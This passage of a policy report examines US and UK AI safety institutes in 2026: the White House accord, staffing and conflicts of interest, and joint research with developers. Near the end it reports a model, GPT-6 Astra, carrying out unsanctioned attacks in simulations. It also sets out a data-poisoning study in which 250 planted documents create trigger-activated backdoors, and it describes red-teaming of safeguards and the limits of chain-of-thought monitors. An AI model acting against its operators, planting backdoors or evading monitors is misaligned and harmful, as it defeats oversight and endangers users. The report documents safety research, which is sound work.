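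On 12 June, within days of the reported instruction, another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that in effect required the company to switch both models off for every customer worldwide. According to Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, officials reportedly acted after Amazon told them how a user could get round the safeguards. The controls depended on a weakness in particular models, so they were not a structural constraint in the sense used here. They do show that the government could compel a developer through export law, a power that the institute's agreements did not provide.

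Members of both parties protested against the halt. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the institute publish as much as possible. His office published the letter as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with the institute. His case for publication was mainly economic. He argued that open findings help companies and outside researchers build better models and tests, and that the institute had used its reports on DeepSeek to warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese products.

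Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked Lutnick to justify three actions reported in the press: the White House's removal of Burns and Fall, the blocking of the institute's reports, and the institute's removal of documentation about its testing agreements. Khanna also complained that the institute no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to study them. He asked for answers by 1 September.

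In their letters, both lawmakers relied heavily on arguments about competition with China. Budd treated the developers as partners who benefit from the institute's research, and neither lawmaker accused them of arranging the halt.

### The September accord

On 29 September President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft is not among them, although it has a testing agreement with the institute. Meta signed the accord but was not named in the May announcement.

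The accord sets out four voluntary steps for companies, of which Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described three:

- Each company puts "robust internal controls" in place.
- An independent external auditor assesses whether those controls work.
- A committee of the company's board evaluates the reports of the internal and external auditors.

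The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems. The accord leaves room for governments to write these steps into law later. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, noted that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

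None of the reported terms gives the institute a role. The auditors are to be independent of the companies, but the published accounts leave out who would judge an auditor's competence, what standard the auditor would apply, and whether anyone outside the company would read the auditor's report. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the arrangement and promised to name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. A month later, according to ABC News, the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

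The accord therefore left the institute's formal role unchanged. But it created a second set of safety promises that the companies can cite and can keep without showing the institute a model.

### A new name and an informal line to the White House

On the day of the accord, the White House also issued an executive order requiring agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so CAISI became CAISSI. Unlike the 2025 name change, this one followed a rule for the whole executive branch, and the accounts of it mention no new policy for the institute.

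A change in whom the staff report to may matter more. Formally, they still report to NIST, whose director is the institute's acting head. But two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the institute, and the version of the AP report published by ABC News does not name the office.

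Critics of the arrangement feared that the White House would politicise technical findings or soften them to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the institute more attention and money. Both outcomes are possible, because an informal line leaves few records. If a White House official asked the institute to drop a study and staff agreed by phone, Congress and the developer concerned might not find out. A formal transfer would at least have made clear who was responsible.

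### What the events of 2026 reveal about influence

OpenAI published a plan for the institute on the day Trump signed the executive order. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asked policymakers to make CAISI permanent by law, fund it properly and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. It wanted the institute to have access to classified computing and be able to hire quickly, including through temporary tours of duty for experienced AI researchers. Under the plan, once the institute had enough expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release, and developers would publish the findings with their responses.

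These proposals would have strengthened the institute considerably, but CAISI could only have recommended changes to a model, not blocked its release. If the institute missed a deadline set by law, the developer could have gone ahead without penalty. A federal framework would also have overridden state laws on the same risks. OpenAI also urged the institute to make recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, an urgent research priority and to work with developers on ways to measure it.

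The administration did nearly the opposite. Within about a week the institute reportedly received an instruction to stop publishing, and the executive order had put other agencies in charge of the new tests. In November the institute still had no permanent director, and its allocation was $10 million. OpenAI's request did not protect the institute, even though the company had one of the two oldest testing agreements with it. The accord did include something close to another OpenAI proposal, regular audits by an outside body. But its reported terms include neither the common audit standards nor the penalties for companies that broke the rules, both of which OpenAI had wanted.

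The Burns episode also counts against a simple account of capture. A director who had worked at two frontier developers would have been an obvious route for cultural capture, and if the Washington Post's sources were right, the White House closed that route because of the developer connection. But it objected to only one company, with which it was already in dispute. The episode is no evidence that the administration wanted to keep the whole industry at a distance. Five months later, the president hosted Anthropic's chief executive at the White House to sign the accord.

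These decisions suggest that the institute has limited control over its own priorities. Senior officials can change its name, its director, its subject matter and its right to publish. A developer that wanted to shape federal testing would therefore gain more by persuading the White House than by persuading the institute's scientists. Developers had many chances to do so. Technology companies met the cyber director's office before the order, major developers reviewed the finished framework before anyone else outside government, and their executives signed the accord in person.

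Those meetings show that the companies participated, but there is less evidence that they changed a decision. The most suggestive evidence comes from the Gizmodo article. An earlier draft of the executive order reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine a model before release, and the signed version allows up to 30. Developers had a clear motive to ask for a shorter review because they were competing to release their next models. But the article does not report that any of them did, and officials could have made the change themselves because they wanted American models on the market quickly.

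## Developer staff and former staff inside the UK AI Security Institute

British ministers have treated experience at a developer as a qualification, whereas the White House reportedly forced Collin Burns out of the US institute because of a connection with Anthropic. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became the UK institute's chief technology officer and went on to advise two prime ministers. Published documents identify several other former developer employees at the UK institute, but nobody who worked there while still employed by a frontier developer.

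### Secondees and former employees

Secondees and former employees have different conflicts of interest. An OpenAI researcher on secondment would expect to return to OpenAI, perhaps after seeing test results for an unreleased Anthropic model. The main dangers would be divided loyalty and leaks to a competitor. A former researcher takes no orders from the company but may still own shares in it or hope to return.

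Companies had offered secondees to the British government by late 2023, but no published list shows whether it accepted any. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the institute's predecessor, names only two secondees, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang. They came from a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to help develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. The taskforce also said its team included researchers "with experience from DeepMind, Microsoft" and three research groups outside industry, wording that normally refers to past jobs.

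The AI Security Institute still allows for secondments. Its *Careers* page tells secondees that their benefits may differ from those of full-time employees, but does not name the organisations that send them. The National Archives' *Secondments from AI & Tech Companies* reproduces a freedom of information request for the number of secondees from such companies since 5 July 2024, with each person's employer, dates, duties and funding. The archive replied that it had had none. Officials at the institute could easily clarify who sends its secondees by answering the same questions.

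The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent until July 2026, did borrow staff from other technology organisations, none of them a frontier developer. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported three cases:

- Faculty, a British AI consultancy, sent a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024.
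- The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, paid for its policy adviser Tom Westgarth to spend 11 months in the department from November 2024. Westgarth's LinkedIn page described giving a "strategic steer" on the government's AI plan.
- Laura Gilbert, a senior civil servant who had left government, went back for four months to hand over a technical team. The article's opening attributes the loan to the Tony Blair Institute, but Gilbert called it a secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology.

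DSIT has also run formal placement schemes. techUK's *DSIT opportunities* advertised 25 part-time, one-year places for industry experts, and Tech Monitor described an earlier programme with placements of up to nine months.

The three cases show how little the department publishes about people on loan, but they are not evidence about the institute's staff, because none of the three people is reported to have worked there. The government told openDemocracy that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from industry and universities, and that the usual propriety rules applied. It declined to explain what the Faculty employee had done.

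### Who has led the institute's research

| Person | Post at the institute | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair from June 2023 | Technology investor |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director, until 2025 | Prime Minister's private office |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director from 2025 | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Henry de Zoete | Director by November 2026 | AI adviser to Rishi Sunak as Prime Minister |
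| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer until September 2026, then vice-chair | OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist; no longer in post | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Yarin Gal | Research director; no longer in post | University of Oxford |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | University of Oxford and Google DeepMind |

The directors in the table came from government. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted Beaumont's appointment as confirming the institute's focus on national security. De Zoete had worked part-time at DSIT on AI and investment, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. He now shares the director's job with Nate Burnikell, according to their job titles in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). People from developers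 and universities have held the technical posts, which are more directly involved in choosing experiments.

Leung had the widest reach, because she was helping to run the institute's research while advising the politicians who would act on it. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build the institute's "technical research capability and programme of work". From August 2025 she also reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary as AI adviser, dividing her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. Her new role as vice-chair runs alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

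These posts gave former developer staff a chance to shape the research agenda, though their job titles do not prove that they changed it. The published research areas include alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and control (how to supervise a system that may not), which developers also study. But the AI Security Institute's *About* page also lists the use of AI to influence people's views and ways to make society more resilient as AI spreads.

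At least one of the institute's research topics, whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help, has a traceable history. In 2023 the taskforce partnered with ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for "autonomous replication and adaptation" before their release. Two people outside the permanent staff also brought developer experience. Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's coding model Codex, directed the taskforce's work with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm.

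An idea that ARC Evals had tested with two developers reached the public agenda within a few months. But the taskforce chose its own partners, and nothing in its report suggests that either company asked for the topic. The most likely explanation is that only a few dozen specialists knew how to do this kind of work, and most of them had already worked for or with a developer.

### Pay and recruitment

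Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, The Star reported in May 2026. Many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A package of $2 million a year would be about ten times the institute's maximum for these staff. The institute pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary to their pensions. These terms are generous for the civil service.

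In 2023 the taskforce called AI researchers "some of the hardest people to hire in the world". When Hogarth arrived that June, the department had one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the taskforce said its researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs.

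A pay gap this large probably affects who applies. The job will appeal most to people early in their careers, people who have already made money, and people who think the risks are serious enough to justify the lower pay. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, was 25 in May 2026 and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The institute also advertises access to several companies' unreleased models, which few employers can offer. A developer that withdrew its model would therefore make the institute a less attractive place to work, as well as ending a test.

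Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", the same phrase OpenAI used in its plan for the American institute. People who expect to leave have a reason not to antagonize developers that may hire them next, though there is no documented case of this softening a finding. The Star reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested.

Staff from other governments could reduce the institute's dependence on developers. Britain and the United States agreed in 2025 to exchange staff between their institutes, according to Transformer. But the American institute is recruiting from the same small field.

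### Ian Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had invested in AI companies before the government asked him to assess their products. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* identifies four holdings that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. On his appointment in June 2023, Hogarth agreed terms with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior official:

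- He would hold no investments directly related to the taskforce's work. He has disposed of his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, which officials considered outside its scope.
- The sale price was the value of the shares on the date he became chair, whatever they were worth when the sale took place.
- He made arrangements to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.
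- He would take no part in purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He would not pass non-public information from his government role to his outside interests.

Under the price rule, if a stake was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £300,000 by the time a buyer was ready, Hogarth would still receive £100,000. Unlike in an ordinary sale, he could not profit from a favourable test result or a rise in the market after his appointment, so he had no reason to delay the sale.

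The decision cost Hogarth a good deal of money. The Star put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion, 225 times as much. An early investor's gain would have been smaller, because each new issue of shares reduces existing holders' percentage of the company. Hogarth said that he had a mortgage and that the decision "wasn't a trivial" one.

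The terms let Hogarth keep some financial interests. He remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and out of decisions on any direct economic interest of his own in such companies. The terms make an exception where he counts as a minority passive investor in a collective fund. Officials judged his other declared investments, and his wife's investments, irrelevant to the institute. The register does not list them all, so outsiders have to trust the officials' judgement.

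Even perfect financial rules would not change how a person thinks. An investor who sells shares in Anthropic may still believe what made the company seem a good investment, such as the idea that careful testing can make powerful models safe enough to release. A former OpenAI researcher may believe the same without owning any shares. Recusal cannot help, because the belief would affect nearly every decision about what to study. Some people, however, leave developers because they no longer share the company's view.

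A mixture of backgrounds is a better safeguard against a shared outlook. The taskforce's first advisory board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the director of GCHQ and a practising family doctor, as well as Christiano. But board members can only advise, and most had other full-time jobs. The permanent staff decide day to day which experiments to run, amid a political argument over regulation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that the institute was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

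### From government to Anthropic

People also move from government to developers. Britain's business appointment rules restrict ministers and civil servants for one or two years after they leave, depending on seniority. Departments can forbid lobbying or impose a waiting period. DSIT publishes its decisions only for senior civil servants and special advisers of equivalent rank, so a junior researcher's move from the institute to OpenAI would not appear in them.

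In its decisions for 2025, DSIT recorded two officials who joined Anthropic. Neither official's job title places them at the institute. Daisy McGregor, deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February and joined the company's external affairs staff in London 18 days later. The department barred McGregor from dealing with the government for three months and, for a year, from lobbying for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular. It still allowed McGregor to work on "all aspects" of the memorandum of understanding that the company had signed with the government that February. James Lowe, head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and started a technical job at Anthropic the next day. Lowe had to protect privileged information but faced no waiting period or lobbying ban.

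Under the memorandum, Anthropic is to work with the institute on research and on evaluating security risks, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Rishi Sunak. McGregor's conditions therefore allowed McGregor to represent the company, after three months, in an arrangement that included the institute's research. The published decision does not show whether McGregor had worked on the memorandum while in government.

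Sunak, who founded the institute as Prime Minister, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025 and said that the pay would go to charity. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments found that the job could not reasonably be seen as a reward for decisions in office. Sunak had met the company once, at a roundtable, and may also have encountered it at large events. He could advise it on strategy, economics and geopolitics but could not lobby or initiate contact with the UK government on its behalf. Those restrictions expired in July 2026, two years after his premiership ended. In June 2025 the committee also published advice on Liam Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff, who was taking a job in Anthropic's external affairs team.

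The DSIT (2026) lists for January to March 2026 contain four senior departures from the department, none to a frontier developer. One official, the head of AI incubation, went to the Tony Blair Institute.

### Matt Clifford, Anthropic and ARIA

Matt Clifford's case worried Parliament more because he intended to work for Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science and is separate from the institute. He had chaired ARIA since it began. He had also been vice-chair of the 2023 taskforce's advisory board and, until July 2025, the Prime Minister's AI adviser. He became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026).

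The science minister later told Parliament that officials learned of Clifford's planned appointment on 31 July 2026 and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and information from ARIA could not be used to help the company. The appointment became public on 2 September.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". In the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment officials had made, and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve.

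Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, saying he did not want the Anthropic job to become a distraction. Stan noted that The Guardian described his departure as forced by pressure from senior MPs. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quoted Onwurah as saying that "questions remain".

In 2024 someone had already asked the government for Clifford's declarations of interests because he held shares in Faculty while in a government post. DSIT's *Response* (2024) released only part of the information.

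Hogarth had sold his holdings, whereas Clifford would have stayed on a developer's payroll and relied on recusal. Clifford's conflict of interest would have been closer to a secondee's than to a former employee's. The conflict continued after he resigned because McDonald agreed that he would remain chair until 6 November, about nine weeks after the Anthropic job became public. For that period the department tightened the terms by barring ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic and requiring it to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

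McDonald said he was confident in these measures but asked officials to look for ways the department could handle conflicts better. His reply did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal would not be enough.

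## Joint research between the UK institute and developers

The British government signed at least four memoranda with AI developers in 2025. One was the memorandum that Daisy McGregor could work on at Anthropic. The others were with OpenAI in July, Google DeepMind in December and Cohere, a Canadian company. The agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include both research with the AI Security Institute and plans for using each company's products in Britain. The institute has since written papers with developers and helped them repair their safeguards.

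### From testing to shared research

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, according to a UK government report. The AI Security Institute began testing models before release within about three months. A year after the summit, the institute named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it.

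In this period the institute relied on developers for access but limited what they could learn about its tests. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains that the institute picked the risks with the greatest potential for harm, preferring subjects where government had special expertise and where it would not duplicate other people's work. It needed developers to provide a version of the model that answers harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to train the model further, and regular talks with their engineers. It also wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, and it tried to share enough for them to trust the results without revealing its full method, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass.

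Joint research requires more openness between the institute and developers than testing does. In December 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was extending its work with the institute from testing to "wider, more foundational, research". By then the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), and it continued to test models from the companies it wrote papers with. Government scientists who spend months on a paper with a company's researchers learn where that company's models are weak, but they may also find it harder to be blunt about its next model.

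### The new name and the Anthropic agreement

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced the agreement with Anthropic. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

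Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and the record mostly supports this. In October 2024 the institute's priorities were misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Bias was not on that list, and the societal impacts team was already looking at crime. In a letter to Chi Onwurah's select committee ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) pointed to other programmes in his department that dealt with bias. He kept dangers from the models themselves, as opposed to people misusing them, within the institute's remit. The institute also continued to research how AI affects the public, and in December 2025 it published a study in the journal *Science* on AI persuasion, with more than 76,000 participants.

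Although the new remit and the agreement with Anthropic were announced together, neither the press release nor Kyle's letter mentions a request from a company, and the press release credits the agreement to a different part of government, the new Sovereign AI unit. Kyle told the committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. Politics probably mattered as well, since the government wanted investment and good relations with Washington and so had its own reasons to drop the word "safety". President Trump had revoked the previous American AI policy three weeks before the announcement, and NIST removed fairness from its consortium agreement three weeks after it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that "we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists".

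### Research clauses among economic promises

DSIT has published the full text of the agreements with the three frontier developers: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (all 2025). All three are voluntary and not legally binding. The memorandum with Cohere also includes a commitment to work with the institute, according to Beaumont.

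| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Economic and public-service plans | Online government services; help for start-ups and universities; the AI supply chain | AI in government and business; possible part in AI Growth Zones (areas set aside for data centres) | "Gemini for Government"; a version of Gemini for English schools; automated laboratories; science tools |
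| Work with the institute | Continued research on capabilities and security risks | "May include" information-sharing, safety research and safeguards | Priority access to models; exchange of technical information; joint research |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

Research with the institute takes up one paragraph of the Anthropic memorandum and comes in the last main section of the other two. OpenAI's wording is the loosest, since the company could decline every item listed after "may include" and still comply with the memorandum. The companies' own announcements also emphasised other goals. Anthropic concentrated on public services, and OpenAI (2025) presented its partnership as a way to deliver "AI-driven growth".

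One of the economic plans soon led to work. Anthropic later announced that the department had chosen it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice for job seekers. The department was therefore both Anthropic's customer and the parent of the institute that tested Anthropic's models. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government contracts. That clause protects rival bidders but does not address the case of a department that relies on a supplier for a public service and would rather not hear bad news about the supplier's models.

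Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that officials who depend on OpenAI's tools might favour the company in policy decisions. It also noted that the memorandum left the government free to accept a rival's offer. No published case shows the institute softening a finding to protect a supplier, but the incentive exists whenever one department both buys from a company and oversees the testing of its products. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 put some distance between it and the department that had signed the memoranda.

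### What Google DeepMind agreed to share

Google DeepMind signed two memoranda in December 2025. The published one, between the department and Google LLC, creates no financial commitments and runs until about the end of 2028. Under it, the company gives the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models and exchanges information about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum does not define "priority", so the institute is not guaranteed a minimum number of days with a model before release.

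The second memorandum covers joint research between Google DeepMind and AISI. Neither side's announcement reproduces its text. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. Isaac and Larter also mention access to the company's proprietary models.

The two announcements list partly overlapping topics. Both include AI's effect on the economy and monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. On the economy, the company adds that researchers will simulate real work tasks, experts will score them, and the team will sort them by features such as complexity to help predict effects on jobs. Only the company's list includes "socioaffective misalignment", which occurs when a model follows its instructions correctly but harms people's wellbeing.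 For example, a companion chatbot might encourage a lonely user to stop seeing friends.

This discrepancy is probably minor, because the institute introduced its two topics with the word "include" and Beaumont named all three 11 days later. The two sides' accounts of the topics' origins are more informative. Isaac and Larter connect chain-of-thought monitoring and socioaffective misalignment to research that Google DeepMind had already done, and present all three topics as areas where the company's expertise can help. A reader could conclude that the institute joined the company's existing programme.

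But the institute had already shown interest in two of the topics. It had contributed to an earlier paper on chain-of-thought monitoring with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and its 2024 priorities included psychological risks to users. In May 2026 it also agreed with Microsoft to study how conversational AI behaves with users in sensitive contexts, as AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* records. The institute's own interest is a likely reason that similar subjects appear in its partnerships with two developers. The Microsoft agreement also covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and the company announced it alongside its American agreement in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

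Google DeepMind has a position to defend on chain of thought. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) believe that their safety team at the company helped persuade the field to treat written reasoning as useful and worth preserving. They accept that this reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. They argue that this happens mainly on easy tasks, where the model could do without written reasoning, and that on tasks hard enough to require long reasoning, the model has to write down the steps, which a monitor can read. A public institute that co-signs this view gives it extra weight, but it can also test the view, for example by looking for hard tasks that a model completes while keeping its intentions out of the text.

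Few results are public so far. Shah and Farquhar mention one study with the institute, on the practical difficulties of monitoring AI agents that a company has deployed, which is close to the first topic but not the same. The titles and summaries on the AISI blog up to late October 2026 do not identify a joint study with Google DeepMind on any of the three topics.

### Repairing safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI

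The institute's closest technical work with developers has been on safeguards, the filters and monitors that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Government testers look for ways past the safeguards, the company fixes the weaknesses they find, and the testers try again.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this joint work on two products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May to August 2025, the institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its products, improve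 its enforcement and retrain some of its filters.

Anthropic gave similar access to several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects attempts to bypass a model's rules. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company reported that one finding by the British and American testers led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw.

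These changes affected products that very large numbers of people use, and they're the clearest evidence that joint work has influenced developers. But nearly all the public detail comes from the companies. Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025. The institute published a few paragraphs in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and referred readers to the companies' websites for the rest. NIST did the same for the American institute later that month.

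OpenAI reported the UK institute's view that the collaboration had "substantially strengthened" the safeguards, but the institute's own statement did not include that assessment. The institute presumably agreed with the wording, since it recommended OpenAI's post, but OpenAI still decided how to present an evaluation of itself. There are good reasons not to publish working attacks, but they would not have prevented the institute from publishing its own count of the flaws and how many remained open.

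The institute said this work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help leading developers make their systems more secure. More secure systems also benefit the public, although a company's products and reputation benefit first.

### The data-poisoning study

A paper from October 2025 shows more about the division of labour because it lists what each author did. It is about data poisoning, which means planting text in the data a model learns from. Attackers can use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where almost anyone can post. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

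Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model regardless of its size. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones, each made from the opening of a normal document, the trigger and several hundred tokens of gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

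Training on 250 poisoned documents was enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably damaged text. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents supplied about 420,000, or 0.00016 per cent. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the training data, a share used in earlier research, the same model would have required about 155,000 such documents.

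The researchers found the same pattern when they trained existing models further, including with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training developers add later. In its account of the study, Anthropic cautioned that the result might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

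Of the 13 authors, four worked at the AI Security Institute, three at Anthropic and six at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute designed and ran the experiments that led to the central hypothesis. Davies led the project with Robert Kirk, also of the AI Security Institute. Javier Rando of Anthropic designed and ran the 72 main training runs with advice from two Anthropic colleagues.

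The researchers trained the main set of models from scratch. For the other experiments they used Meta's openly available Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface, and Pythia, an open model suite associated with the research group EleutherAI. None of the models was a version of Anthropic's Claude.

According to the paper, the Pythia experiments ran on a public supercomputer, Baskerville. The paper also acknowledges a second, Isambard-AI, without linking it to a particular experiment. It does not identify who supplied the computing power for the 72 main runs. Anthropic may have supplied it, since its employee ran them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for all 72 runs. A thousand chips like those in the earlier example of a computing cap would need about a week. A public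 supercomputer could probably have handled the work, so Anthropic's expertise may have mattered more than its hardware.

A public body and a national research institute supplied the idea for this project, and Anthropic ran the most expensive test of it. The result was inconvenient for the company, which also trains its models on text from the web. AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* and Anthropic's account both give encouraging work on defences as the reason for publishing.

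### Who chooses the topics, and who can hold back a paper

The public record shows where the central idea came from for only one of these projects, the poisoning study, and it does not show who first suggested working together on it. The announcements of the three Google DeepMind topics omit who proposed each one and whether either side rejected any proposals. The safeguard work has an obvious shared motive, but neither company explained who chose biological misuse as the subject for OpenAI or classifiers for Anthropic. Minutes of the meetings where the partners agreed on their topics would settle this, but nobody has published any.

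The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind neither grant nor rule out a company's right to review, delay or veto a publication. The institute's general policy, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, describes AISI as an independent evaluator that aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. A developer could therefore object to publishing an embarrassing detail by arguing that it was proprietary, and the policy excerpt does not establish who would decide.

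A company hardly needs a formal veto over a joint paper, because it can withdraw its contribution. If Anthropic had withdrawn from the poisoning study, the other authors could probably have published the experiments on Pythia and Llama, but they would have lost the 72 models behind the main finding.

The institute's other publications make it unlikely that companies hold a general veto over what it publishes. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, which it could hardly have accessed without the companies' help. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. These publications show that companies do not block every unwelcome result, but not how many results companies delayed or persuaded the institute to leave out.

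### Joint research and limits on development

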